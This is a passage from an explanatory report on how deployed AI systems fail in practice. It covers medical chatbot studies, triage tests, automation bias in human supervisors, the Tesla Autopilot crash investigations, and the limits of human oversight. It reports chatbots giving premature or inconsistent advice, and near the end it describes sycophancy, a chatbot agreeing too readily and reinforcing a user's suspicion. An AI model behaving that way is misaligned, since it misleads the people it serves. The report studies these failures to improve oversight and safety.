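Buyers of other AI systems may not know the limits at all. Matthews describes a second lawsuit against Omnilert, by a student injured in a shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. The student alleges that the software failed to detect the attacker's handgun, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit detection. An operational design domain for a gun detector should cover these conditions, whether or not a court agrees with the student.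 A school could then check each camera against them.

For a car, the stated conditions are mostly physical. A gun detector would need more, because the problem at Kenwood went beyond the light on a bag of chips. Its conditions might also specify how many false alarms to expect each week, who may see an alert before trained staff have reviewed it, and how a cancellation reaches everyone who saw the alert. If the district had written this down before switching the system on, somebody might have asked why principals were getting the alerts.

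A company could write such a statement with conditions so strict that no real school meets them, then blame the school when something goes wrong. A complete list of conditions is also impossible for a model that people can use anywhere, because nobody can think of every condition that matters. The first version of AI Consult sometimes flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, even though Agweyu and colleagues consider it normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Few people would have thought to include altitude in a chatbot's operating conditions.

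Penda could describe its own setting much more precisely, including the tests its clinics offer and the guidelines its staff follow, and it put much of this into the model's instructions. But Penda didn't discover in its own testing that the tool was too slow. It learned this only by watching clinicians use the tool with patients.

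## Why can people do badly with a model that does well alone?

Penda's clinical officers have three years of training, which helps them know what to write down about a patient and when to doubt the tool's advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache has to do both without training. In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reported a randomised experiment on how well people manage this. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind most chatbots.)

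### From the right answer to the wrong decision

Three doctors wrote ten cases of the kind people face at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed responses, listed the conditions each case might involve. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a response and name the conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

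Given the full text of the cases, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of their answers. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, so having a model to talk to seems to have made people worse at this task. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for the people using them. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using models, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

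The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the right answers went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

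The figure in the second row is about 26 percentage points lower than in the first, partly because of what people typed. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

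The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Others focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. Two participants given the case of bleeding around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers fairly present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a clue that a doctor would probably have asked about.

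At least another 34 points are lost between the second row and the third, after the model has mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant, so people were not simply ignoring good advice. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

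The scoring may make the gap in naming conditions look larger than it is. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed five conditions would have more chances than a person who listed one (people listed 1.33 on average). The gap in choosing a response is not affected by this problem and is much smaller. The participants were also healthy and were paid £2.25. Real patients don't have to remember their symptoms from a page, but they may be frightened or in pain, so they could do better or worse than the participants.

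### Why simulated patients missed the problem

Having a second model play the patient is a cheaper way to test conversations. Bean and colleagues also ran 300 conversations with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right response in 57.3%.

The test with simulated patients barely showed which cases were hardest for real people. If it had, it could still have been useful even though its scores were too high. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one case than on another at choosing a response, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

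One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they chose the right response either all ten times or never. The researchers told the simulated patients to use plain language and act as if they had no medical knowledge, but those instructions do not make a model skim the case, leave out where the pain is or end the conversation after one reply.

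Training a simulator on real conversations can help. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found that their simulated users did far too well because they didn't reproduce human mistakes. The researchers then trained the simulator on real people's conversations with models. For conversations with GPT-4o, the correlation between simulated and real scores on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A developer who wants a simulator of this kind has to test with real people first.

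### Exam questions in users' own words

*ChatBench* compared models alone with people using them on questions that have one right answer. The researchers took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for models. They put each question 50 times to both GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then asked people to answer the same questions by chatting with one of the models.

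Only 34% of the conversations resembled the exam, with a user who copied the question almost exactly, a model that answered it and a user who submitted that answer. The researchers looked closely at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times but that a person using it got wrong. There were more than 300 such conversations. In 36% of them the model gave the right answer and the user submitted something else. In 21% the model gave a wrong answer, and in 43% it gave no clear answer. Most of these users had not copied the question, and often they had asked a related one that left out something essential. (The researchers used another copy of GPT-4o to sort the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.)

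In the medical experiment, the right answers were lost at a different stage. By a rough calculation from the table, the model had mentioned a relevant condition in at least half of the conversations after which the user's answer didn't include one. A plausible explanation is that someone who gets "559" from a chatbot can match it to one of four options, while someone who gets three possible illnesses has to choose between them.

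Chang and colleagues also found that the models helped. When people answered a question alone and then again with a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This doesn't contradict the medical experiment, because *ChatBench* compared using a model with having no help, while Bean and colleagues compared it with using the internet.

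The choice of model mattered less once people were involved. Alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 8B. With users, the difference was 9 points, or 5 if the users had first tried the question themselves. An organisation that chose GPT-4o over Llama for its higher exam score would expect a gain several times larger than its users would get.

### A test without users

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test carried out within days of the launch. Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care, and under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. The researchers used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such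 as the patient's race or whether a friend had said the problem was nothing serious. The system had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

The system under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, a figure that made headlines. That was 33 of 64 answers, from just four written cases about two illnesses. Of the 33, 28 concerned asthma attacks and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In a separate set of 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, the system under-triaged none. Including these would reduce the rate from about one in two to one in six. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the system misses emergencies in real life, which depends on what illnesses its users have.

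The system also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to get more care than they needed. It advised most of them to book an appointment and none to go to an emergency department, although Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that they were told to seek immediate care.

OpenAI said it welcomed independent research, according to the news summary *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*. A more detailed challenge to the result came from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic version of the same cases to six other leading models and changed how the models had to answer. On the four emergency cases, they found:

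- 17% under-triage with the original test's wording and format
- 50% with the case in a patient's words and an answer in ordinary prose
- 21% with the case in a patient's words and a one-letter answer

Every prose answer that counted as under-triage was classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. A doctor rated the sampled answers to the two disputed cases as safe. The format can also have the opposite effect. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, three models always recommended emergency care in prose but rarely or never chose the matching letter.

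Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have given different advice in each format, so the results do not prove that the test caused the original failures. Some failures are also hard to blame on the format. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 that included normal results. The patient's statement about the pills and the danger were the same in both sets, so this was a failure of the AI system.

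Since these tests had no users, nothing could get lost between user and model. Comparing them with the experiments on real people suggests a way to locate a failure:

1. Give the model all the relevant facts. If its advice is bad, the fault lies in the AI system or in the test.
2. Give it the words that the user typed. If good advice turns bad, the loss occurred on the way in.
3. Compare the advice with what the user did. If the advice was good and the decision was bad, the loss occurred on the way out.

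Knowing where the loss happens doesn't settle who should fix it. Few people know how much the word "suddenly" matters when describing a headache, so a model that asks whether the headache came on suddenly is probably a better remedy than a public campaign about headaches. The third step also matters for judging prose answers like those about ketoacidosis, which nobody gave to patients to see what they would do. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who checks, but may be dangerous for someone who reads only part of the sentence and goes to bed without checking.

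### Has the gap narrowed?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the gap has narrowed. Models with more medical knowledge could help people choose the right response, since the old models chose correctly only 56% of the time on their own. That knowledge could help much less with naming conditions, because the old models were already close to perfect alone and most of the room for improvement is in the conversation between person and model.

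Some newer models do well when tested alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems, compared with 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1.

Newer models can still give advice too early in a conversation. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four scripts that began with vague messages. In one, a patient who was vomiting blamed food poisoning, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. In July 2026 the researchers ran the scripts on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also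 asked questions, but a patient who felt ill might have stopped reading before reaching them. Four scripted conversations can show that the problem persists, but not how often it affects real people.

The closest recent test with real users is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). The study, which Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults, compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an AI agent that guided people through structured preparation for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agent were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and doctors rated its conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe. But people can feel prepared and still make the wrong decision, and those preparing for an appointment have already decided to see a doctor.

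### Models that ask questions

The most thoroughly tested remedy is to have the model ask for what is missing. Hua and colleagues gave models a short instruction to ask a few important questions before giving advice, and none of the 12 first replies then gave home-care advice too early. The instruction was less effective at getting the models to ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked at the start about long-term illnesses or medicines, a question that would have revealed the diabetes.

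People also have to notice the questions a model asks them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google studied people asking about their own health. In an early round, only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the model's questions, because they were scattered through long replies and looked optional. The team then put the questions in one column and the answer so far in another. In a test with 130 people, conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the new version, compared with 3.3 with an ordinary chatbot. (A later section covers the problems with much longer conversations.) People found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but were evenly split on which they would use next time. The team did not measure whether anyone reached a better decision.

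Being asked questions by a chatbot can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday choices such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three answers contained a planted mistake, such as a delivery date after the deadline. People who had been asked questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), so the questions seem to have made them more willing to accept any answer, although they did not report trusting the chatbot more.

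Asking questions can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough mistakes. Suppose that a model that asks no questions makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 answers. At the rates that Zheng and colleagues found, people would accept 39 of them. After answering the model's questions, people would accept 52% of its mistakes, so the questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of the mistakes, leaving fewer than 75, for people to accept fewer in total. Questions might easily do so in medicine, where the missing facts are often decisive, but the experiment did not involve medicine and fixed the number of mistakes in advance.

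People also accepted more of the flawed answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They may have assumed that a chatbot that asked about installing a lock would get the installation right. With a health chatbot, this would mean that people are least careful when checking what it says about the symptoms they have just discussed.

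### Clearer answers and better-prepared users

Researchers have done less to test whether clearer answers help. The medical experiment suggests that answers could be improved by saying which of the possible illnesses is most likely or most dangerous, instead of leaving the user to choose. Stating how sure the model is could also help, but only if the model were less sure when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 answers that treated an emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all 23, so showing users those ratings would have made matters worse.

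The evidence on user training is thinner still, because none of these experiments trained members of the public. The nearest comparison comes from people who already had medical knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 participants, in which students with a model identified the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Knowing which symptoms matter and which suggestions are absurd probably helped, but the cases and the task also differed from those in the public experiment. (Professionals who check a model's work have other difficulties, which the next section covers.)

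Training everyone in medicine is impractical, but a card reminding people with a headache to say where it hurts, how badly and whether it started suddenly would cost almost nothing. Researchers could test the card by giving it to half the participants in an experiment like Bean and colleagues'. They could also compare the card with a model that asks the same three questions, which people could use without a card.

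## When does a human supervisor make an AI system safer?

Members of the public struggle with health chatbots partly because they lack medical training. Professionals who supervise a model have that training, but they may stop checking its work carefully, especially if the model is nearly always right.

### The missed-error calculation

An error gets past a supervisor when the model makes it and the supervisor misses it. If every such error does harm, then

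harm rate = model's error rate × share of errors missed

The table compares an older model with a newer one that makes 60% fewer errors. The figures are invented.

| | Model's error rate | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Newer model, equally careful supervisor | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Newer model, less careful supervisor | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
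| Newer model, careless supervisor | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Newer model, no supervisor | 2% | 100% | 2% |

With the careless supervisor, the newer model does more than twice as much harm as the older one did with a supervisor who caught 90% of its errors. The older model makes 2.5 times as many errors, so the two do equal harm when the newer model's supervisor misses 25% of errors (2.5 × 10%). The newer model does more harm only if its supervisor catches fewer than 75%.

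In some settings, a better model cannot backfire like this. In the first section's dosing example, parents missed half of the older model's mistakes. They would have to miss 2.5 × 50% = 125% of the newer model's mistakes for it to injure as many children, so it would have injured fewer even if no parent had checked anything. The risk is greatest where people currently check well, as in a hospital pharmacy.

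People can miss most of an AI's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced this automation bias but did not remove it. People also accepted many of the planted mistakes in the chatbot experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

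Unlike the other two experiments, a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua, which Margondai and colleagues also describe, tested whether people check less when the model gets better. Recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This is one experiment in one occupation, so it shows that the outcome in the careless row of the table can happen, but not how often.

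### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better model. Suppose each check takes three minutes. With a 5% error rate, a supervisor who catches every error finds one per hour. At 2%, finding one takes two and a half hours, and at 0.1% it takes 50. Most people with other work to do would start skimming long before that.

They also have to judge the error rate from what they see. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors in its first 100 answers (0.99 to the power of 100), so many of its users will start out thinking it is perfect. Those who then check less will find fewer of its errors, which makes it look better still. In a 2025 survey of 319 office workers and other professionals, also in the review by Margondai and colleagues, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its work.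 (That is a correlation, and some of them may have been using the AI for easier tasks.)

Even people who intend to monitor a system closely find it difficult. Experiments on vigilance show that people perform worse the longer they monitor a system that rarely fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the hardest parts to a person. That person now spends most of the time monitoring, which people do badly, and gets less practice at the skills the hard parts require. When the machine fails, the person who must take over is out of practice, has not been following events and may have only seconds to act.

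### Tesla's Autopilot

Driving provides the best-documented example. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. On 23 March 2018, a software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car steered left where the lane markings were worn, into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit. It then accelerated from about 100 to 114 km/h and hit the end of a concrete barrier, fatally injuring the driver. Almost six seconds passed between the steering error and the impact, but he neither braked nor steered. He had probably been playing a game on his phone.

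The driver already knew about the fault. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records show that it had steered left on two earlier mornings, apparently at the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected it within two seconds. Someone who caught this error nine times out of ten would still miss it about once every two weeks if it happened on every drive to work.

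A crash cushion in front of the barrier could also have saved the driver, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier at more than 120 km/h. That car's driver survived, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if California had repaired the cushion in time.

The Board compared this crash with three others between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the driver was not paying attention, and identified two design features that made inattention more likely or more dangerous. One was that the car monitored attention by measuring whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, which is a poor indication of where the driver is looking. In 2018 a driver could, in some conditions, go up to three minutes without touching the wheel before the car gave a warning. The Mountain View driver took his hands off several times for more than 10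 seconds during the last 15 minutes of his drive, and the car gave no warning. Tesla later shortened the intervals, but at 145 km/h a driver could still travel for 10 seconds, or about 400 metres, without a warning. European rules required a warning within 15 seconds at any speed, and Tesla told the Board that its cars in Europe complied.

The other feature was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's instructions said to use it on divided highways without cross traffic, but the software allowed it almost anywhere it could detect lane markings. After the 2016 Williston crash, in which a Tesla hit a crossing truck, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to suitable roads. The other five replied with the steps they were taking, but Tesla did not respond. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck at Delray Beach, Florida,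 killing the Tesla's driver. The highway had more than 34 side roads and driveways in the surrounding five miles. Tesla's position was that "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", which is close to the old view of road safety that Nader attacked.

The American road regulator, NHTSA, later examined a much larger set of crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes, about half of which investigators set aside because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was irrelevant. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

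- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard
- 145 in which the car lost grip, for example on a wet road
- 111 in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the danger had been visible, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

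| Time the danger was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of the drivers therefore had at least five seconds. In 82% of the crashes where investigators could see the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

A handover can go badly when a driver switches off Autopilot's steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 such cases that investigators studied in detail, the crash came within five seconds. Rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part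 in the driving at all.

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", arguing that it suggests the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist" or "team". This is plausible, but the agency did not test the effect of the name separately from the rest of the design. The name probably didn't mislead the Mountain View driver, because his wife remembered somebody telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, and he had seen the system fail.

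None of this shows whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. The investigators studied crashes, so they did not count the occasions when a driver caught the car's mistake. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

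### The recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States and changed the software to strengthen the warnings. By April 2024, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software and had opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency's tests with the cabin camera covered found no difference in when the warnings began. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. But the 20 crashes can't show whether the update helped without data on the distance driven before and after it.

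According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, now have the update. But Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that seem to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that the safeguards can fail, but they don't show how often this happens.

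US safety agencies have since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that responds to traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires a fully attentive driver. NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it stepped up another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. The NTSB concluded in April that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

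NHTSA opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance between 2016 and June 2026, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a crash in which the driver had overridden the system, so not every such crash happens because a driver fails to step in.

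### Who should have the last word?

Overriding a machine can add errors as well as remove them, which the missed-error calculation leaves out. If a supervisor also spoils some of the model's correct answers, then

final error rate = e × m + (1 − e) × r

where e is the model's error rate, m is the share of errors the supervisor misses and r is the share of correct answers the supervisor changes to wrong ones. Take the newer model from the table, with e = 2% and m = 60%. In every 100 answers, the careless supervisor corrects 0.8 errors on average. If the same person spoils more than about 1 in 120 of the 98 correct answers, the final error rate will be higher than with no supervisor.

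The largest review of experiments on this question suggests that such losses are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

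The result depended on which was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
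| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. When participants were asked to spot fake reviews, they did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The review's results varied enormously between experiments, so they do not show that combining people and AI is a mistake in general. The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks such as writing, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used simpler AI than today's. AI has improved greatly since then, so adding a person probably now makes the results worse in more tasks.

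A later experiment with a language model had a similar result. According to Margondai and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. As with the health chatbots in the previous section, the model scored well alone but barely improved people's results.

Combining people and models works better if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because their errors tended to cancel out. A supervisor who simply accepts the model's answer loses this advantage, because the two then make the same mistakes.

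### Losing the skill

A supervisor also needs to stay good at the task. The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. When working without the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

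The fall is large enough to matter for patients, but the doctors may not have lost any skill. Margondai and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study had only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. If the doctors had become worse, one would also expect them to find fewer adenomas per procedure and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly.

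Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether automation weakens people's skills. Airline pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their ability to handle the controls but get worse at working out what has gone wrong and what to do next, which are the skills a supervisor most needs. Reviews of classroom studies, however, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Calculators leave people to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can do the whole task, so the evidence from pilots may be more relevant to AI, though nobody has yet shown this.

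Most trials are poorly designed to find out. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. They separate the overall effect of a tool into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

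The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses the tool. The habituation effect is the further change once they are used to it. Suppose a tool prevents 8 errors per 1,000 decisions on first use, but experienced users check less and 5 of those errors return. The overall benefit is 3, but a short trial would show a benefit closer to 8. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. The colonoscopy study was trying to measure this effect.

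In one proposed trial, some people always have the AI tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. If a hospital group ran this trial with colonoscopy, differences between patients would be much less likely to explain a fall in detection. Researchers would have to persuade some doctors to give up the AI at a randomly chosen time, after they had grown used to it.

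### What a supervisor needs

These cases suggest five conditions for useful supervision.

Supervisors need enough time to understand the problem and act before the harm happens. In 8 of the 109 Tesla crashes, the danger was visible for less than two seconds, so even an attentive driver might only have reduced the force of the impact. A pharmacist reviewing a dose has more time, unless the hospital expects 60 reviews an hour.

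The supervisor needs evidence that does not come from the model. In the earlier hospital example, three checks failed together because they all relied on the same wrong weight. Explanations and confidence scores from the model may not help much, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average.

A supervisor needs the authority to make a decision take effect. At Kenwood High School, trained reviewers cancelled the false gun alarm within two minutes, but the police came anyway. Authority also lets supervisors ignore good advice, as the clinicians in Nairobi often did.

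People who may have to take over from an AI system need to do the task themselves often enough to stay good at it. Margondai and colleagues recommend scheduling work without the AI, as airlines schedule manual flying practice.

To make an AI system safer, a human supervisor has to be able to tell its bad outputs from its good ones. People could do this when the task was identifying birds, but not when it was detecting fake hotel reviews.

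The driver in Mountain View met most of these conditions. He had nearly six seconds, a clear view, full control of the car and experience of the same error, but he was not looking at the road. These conditions help little if the supervisor is not paying attention, and people are more likely to pay attention when they make a decision at a definite point, such as approving a prescription, than when they watch for hours in case something happens. Where continuous watching is unavoidable, the system has to check that the person is watching, using a more reliable method than measuring force on the steering wheel.

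An organisation can also measure how well its supervisors catch errors. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the model's outputs and counting how many the supervisors find. If they find 60 out of 100, they miss about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove any that the supervisors miss before they reach a patient. Planting errors could also help supervisors stay attentive, because a supervisor who finds one every day has a reason to keep looking.

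Without such a measurement, a human reviewer may provide little more than reassurance. Green (2022), whose work Margondai and colleagues summarise, surveyed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. (A later section covers the legal duties.)

### When to remove the supervisor

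On some tasks, it may be better to let the AI decide alone. If the AI is more accurate than the people checking it, and they cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, their corrections will tend to make the results worse. Reviewing also takes money and attention that an organisation could spend on work its reviewers do well. Margondai and colleagues argue that organisations should give people the work where they add value, such as setting goals and handling exceptions, and openly automate the rest.

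This argument is strong for a task like spotting fake hotel reviews, where mistakes do little harm and somebody can correct them later. It is weaker where a few errors cause most of the harm. A supervisor who introduces ten harmless errors but prevents one fatal dose lowers accuracy but makes patients safer. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled measured accuracy or something similar, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

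The value of a supervisor also depends on how well the AI performs without help. Removing the driver from the Mountain View car would have made it more dangerous, because he had corrected it at least twice. A company that wants to remove the driver has to build a car that can handle its own failures on the roads where it operates, which is much harder than adding a warning chime.

There are options between full supervision and none. An organisation can divide the work in advance, giving the AI the parts it does better and people the rest. Only 3 of the experiments in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues tried this, and their average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance. An organisation can also have the person do the work while the machine checks for mistakes, as with automatic emergency braking and the tool that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi. This keeps the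 person in practice and leaves the monitoring to a machine, which does not get bored.

Even where nobody reviews individual answers, someone has to keep checking a sample, because the cases may change and make a previously accurate model less accurate. A hospital that checks 200 outputs a month would expect to find about 4 errors if the error rate were still 2%, and about 10 if it had risen to 5%.

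## What goes wrong over long use and among many AI agents?

A hospital that checks a sample of single outputs will miss harms that no single output causes. A chatbot can agree with a user a little too readily 500 times, and a reviewer might pass every reply. Eight AI agents can each write a sound part of a program that is dangerous as a whole.

### How agreement builds up

Before each reply, a chatbot's model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose a user starts to suspect that a neighbour is spying on them. The suspicion can grow in four steps:

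1. The user mentions the suspicion tentatively.
2. The model agrees that it sounds worrying. Models tend to agree too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Research summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) traces this partly to training on people's preferences, which reward agreeable answers.
3. The user takes the reply as support and states the suspicion more firmly.
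4. The conversation now contains a confident user and a chatbot that has already agreed, which makes further agreement more likely.

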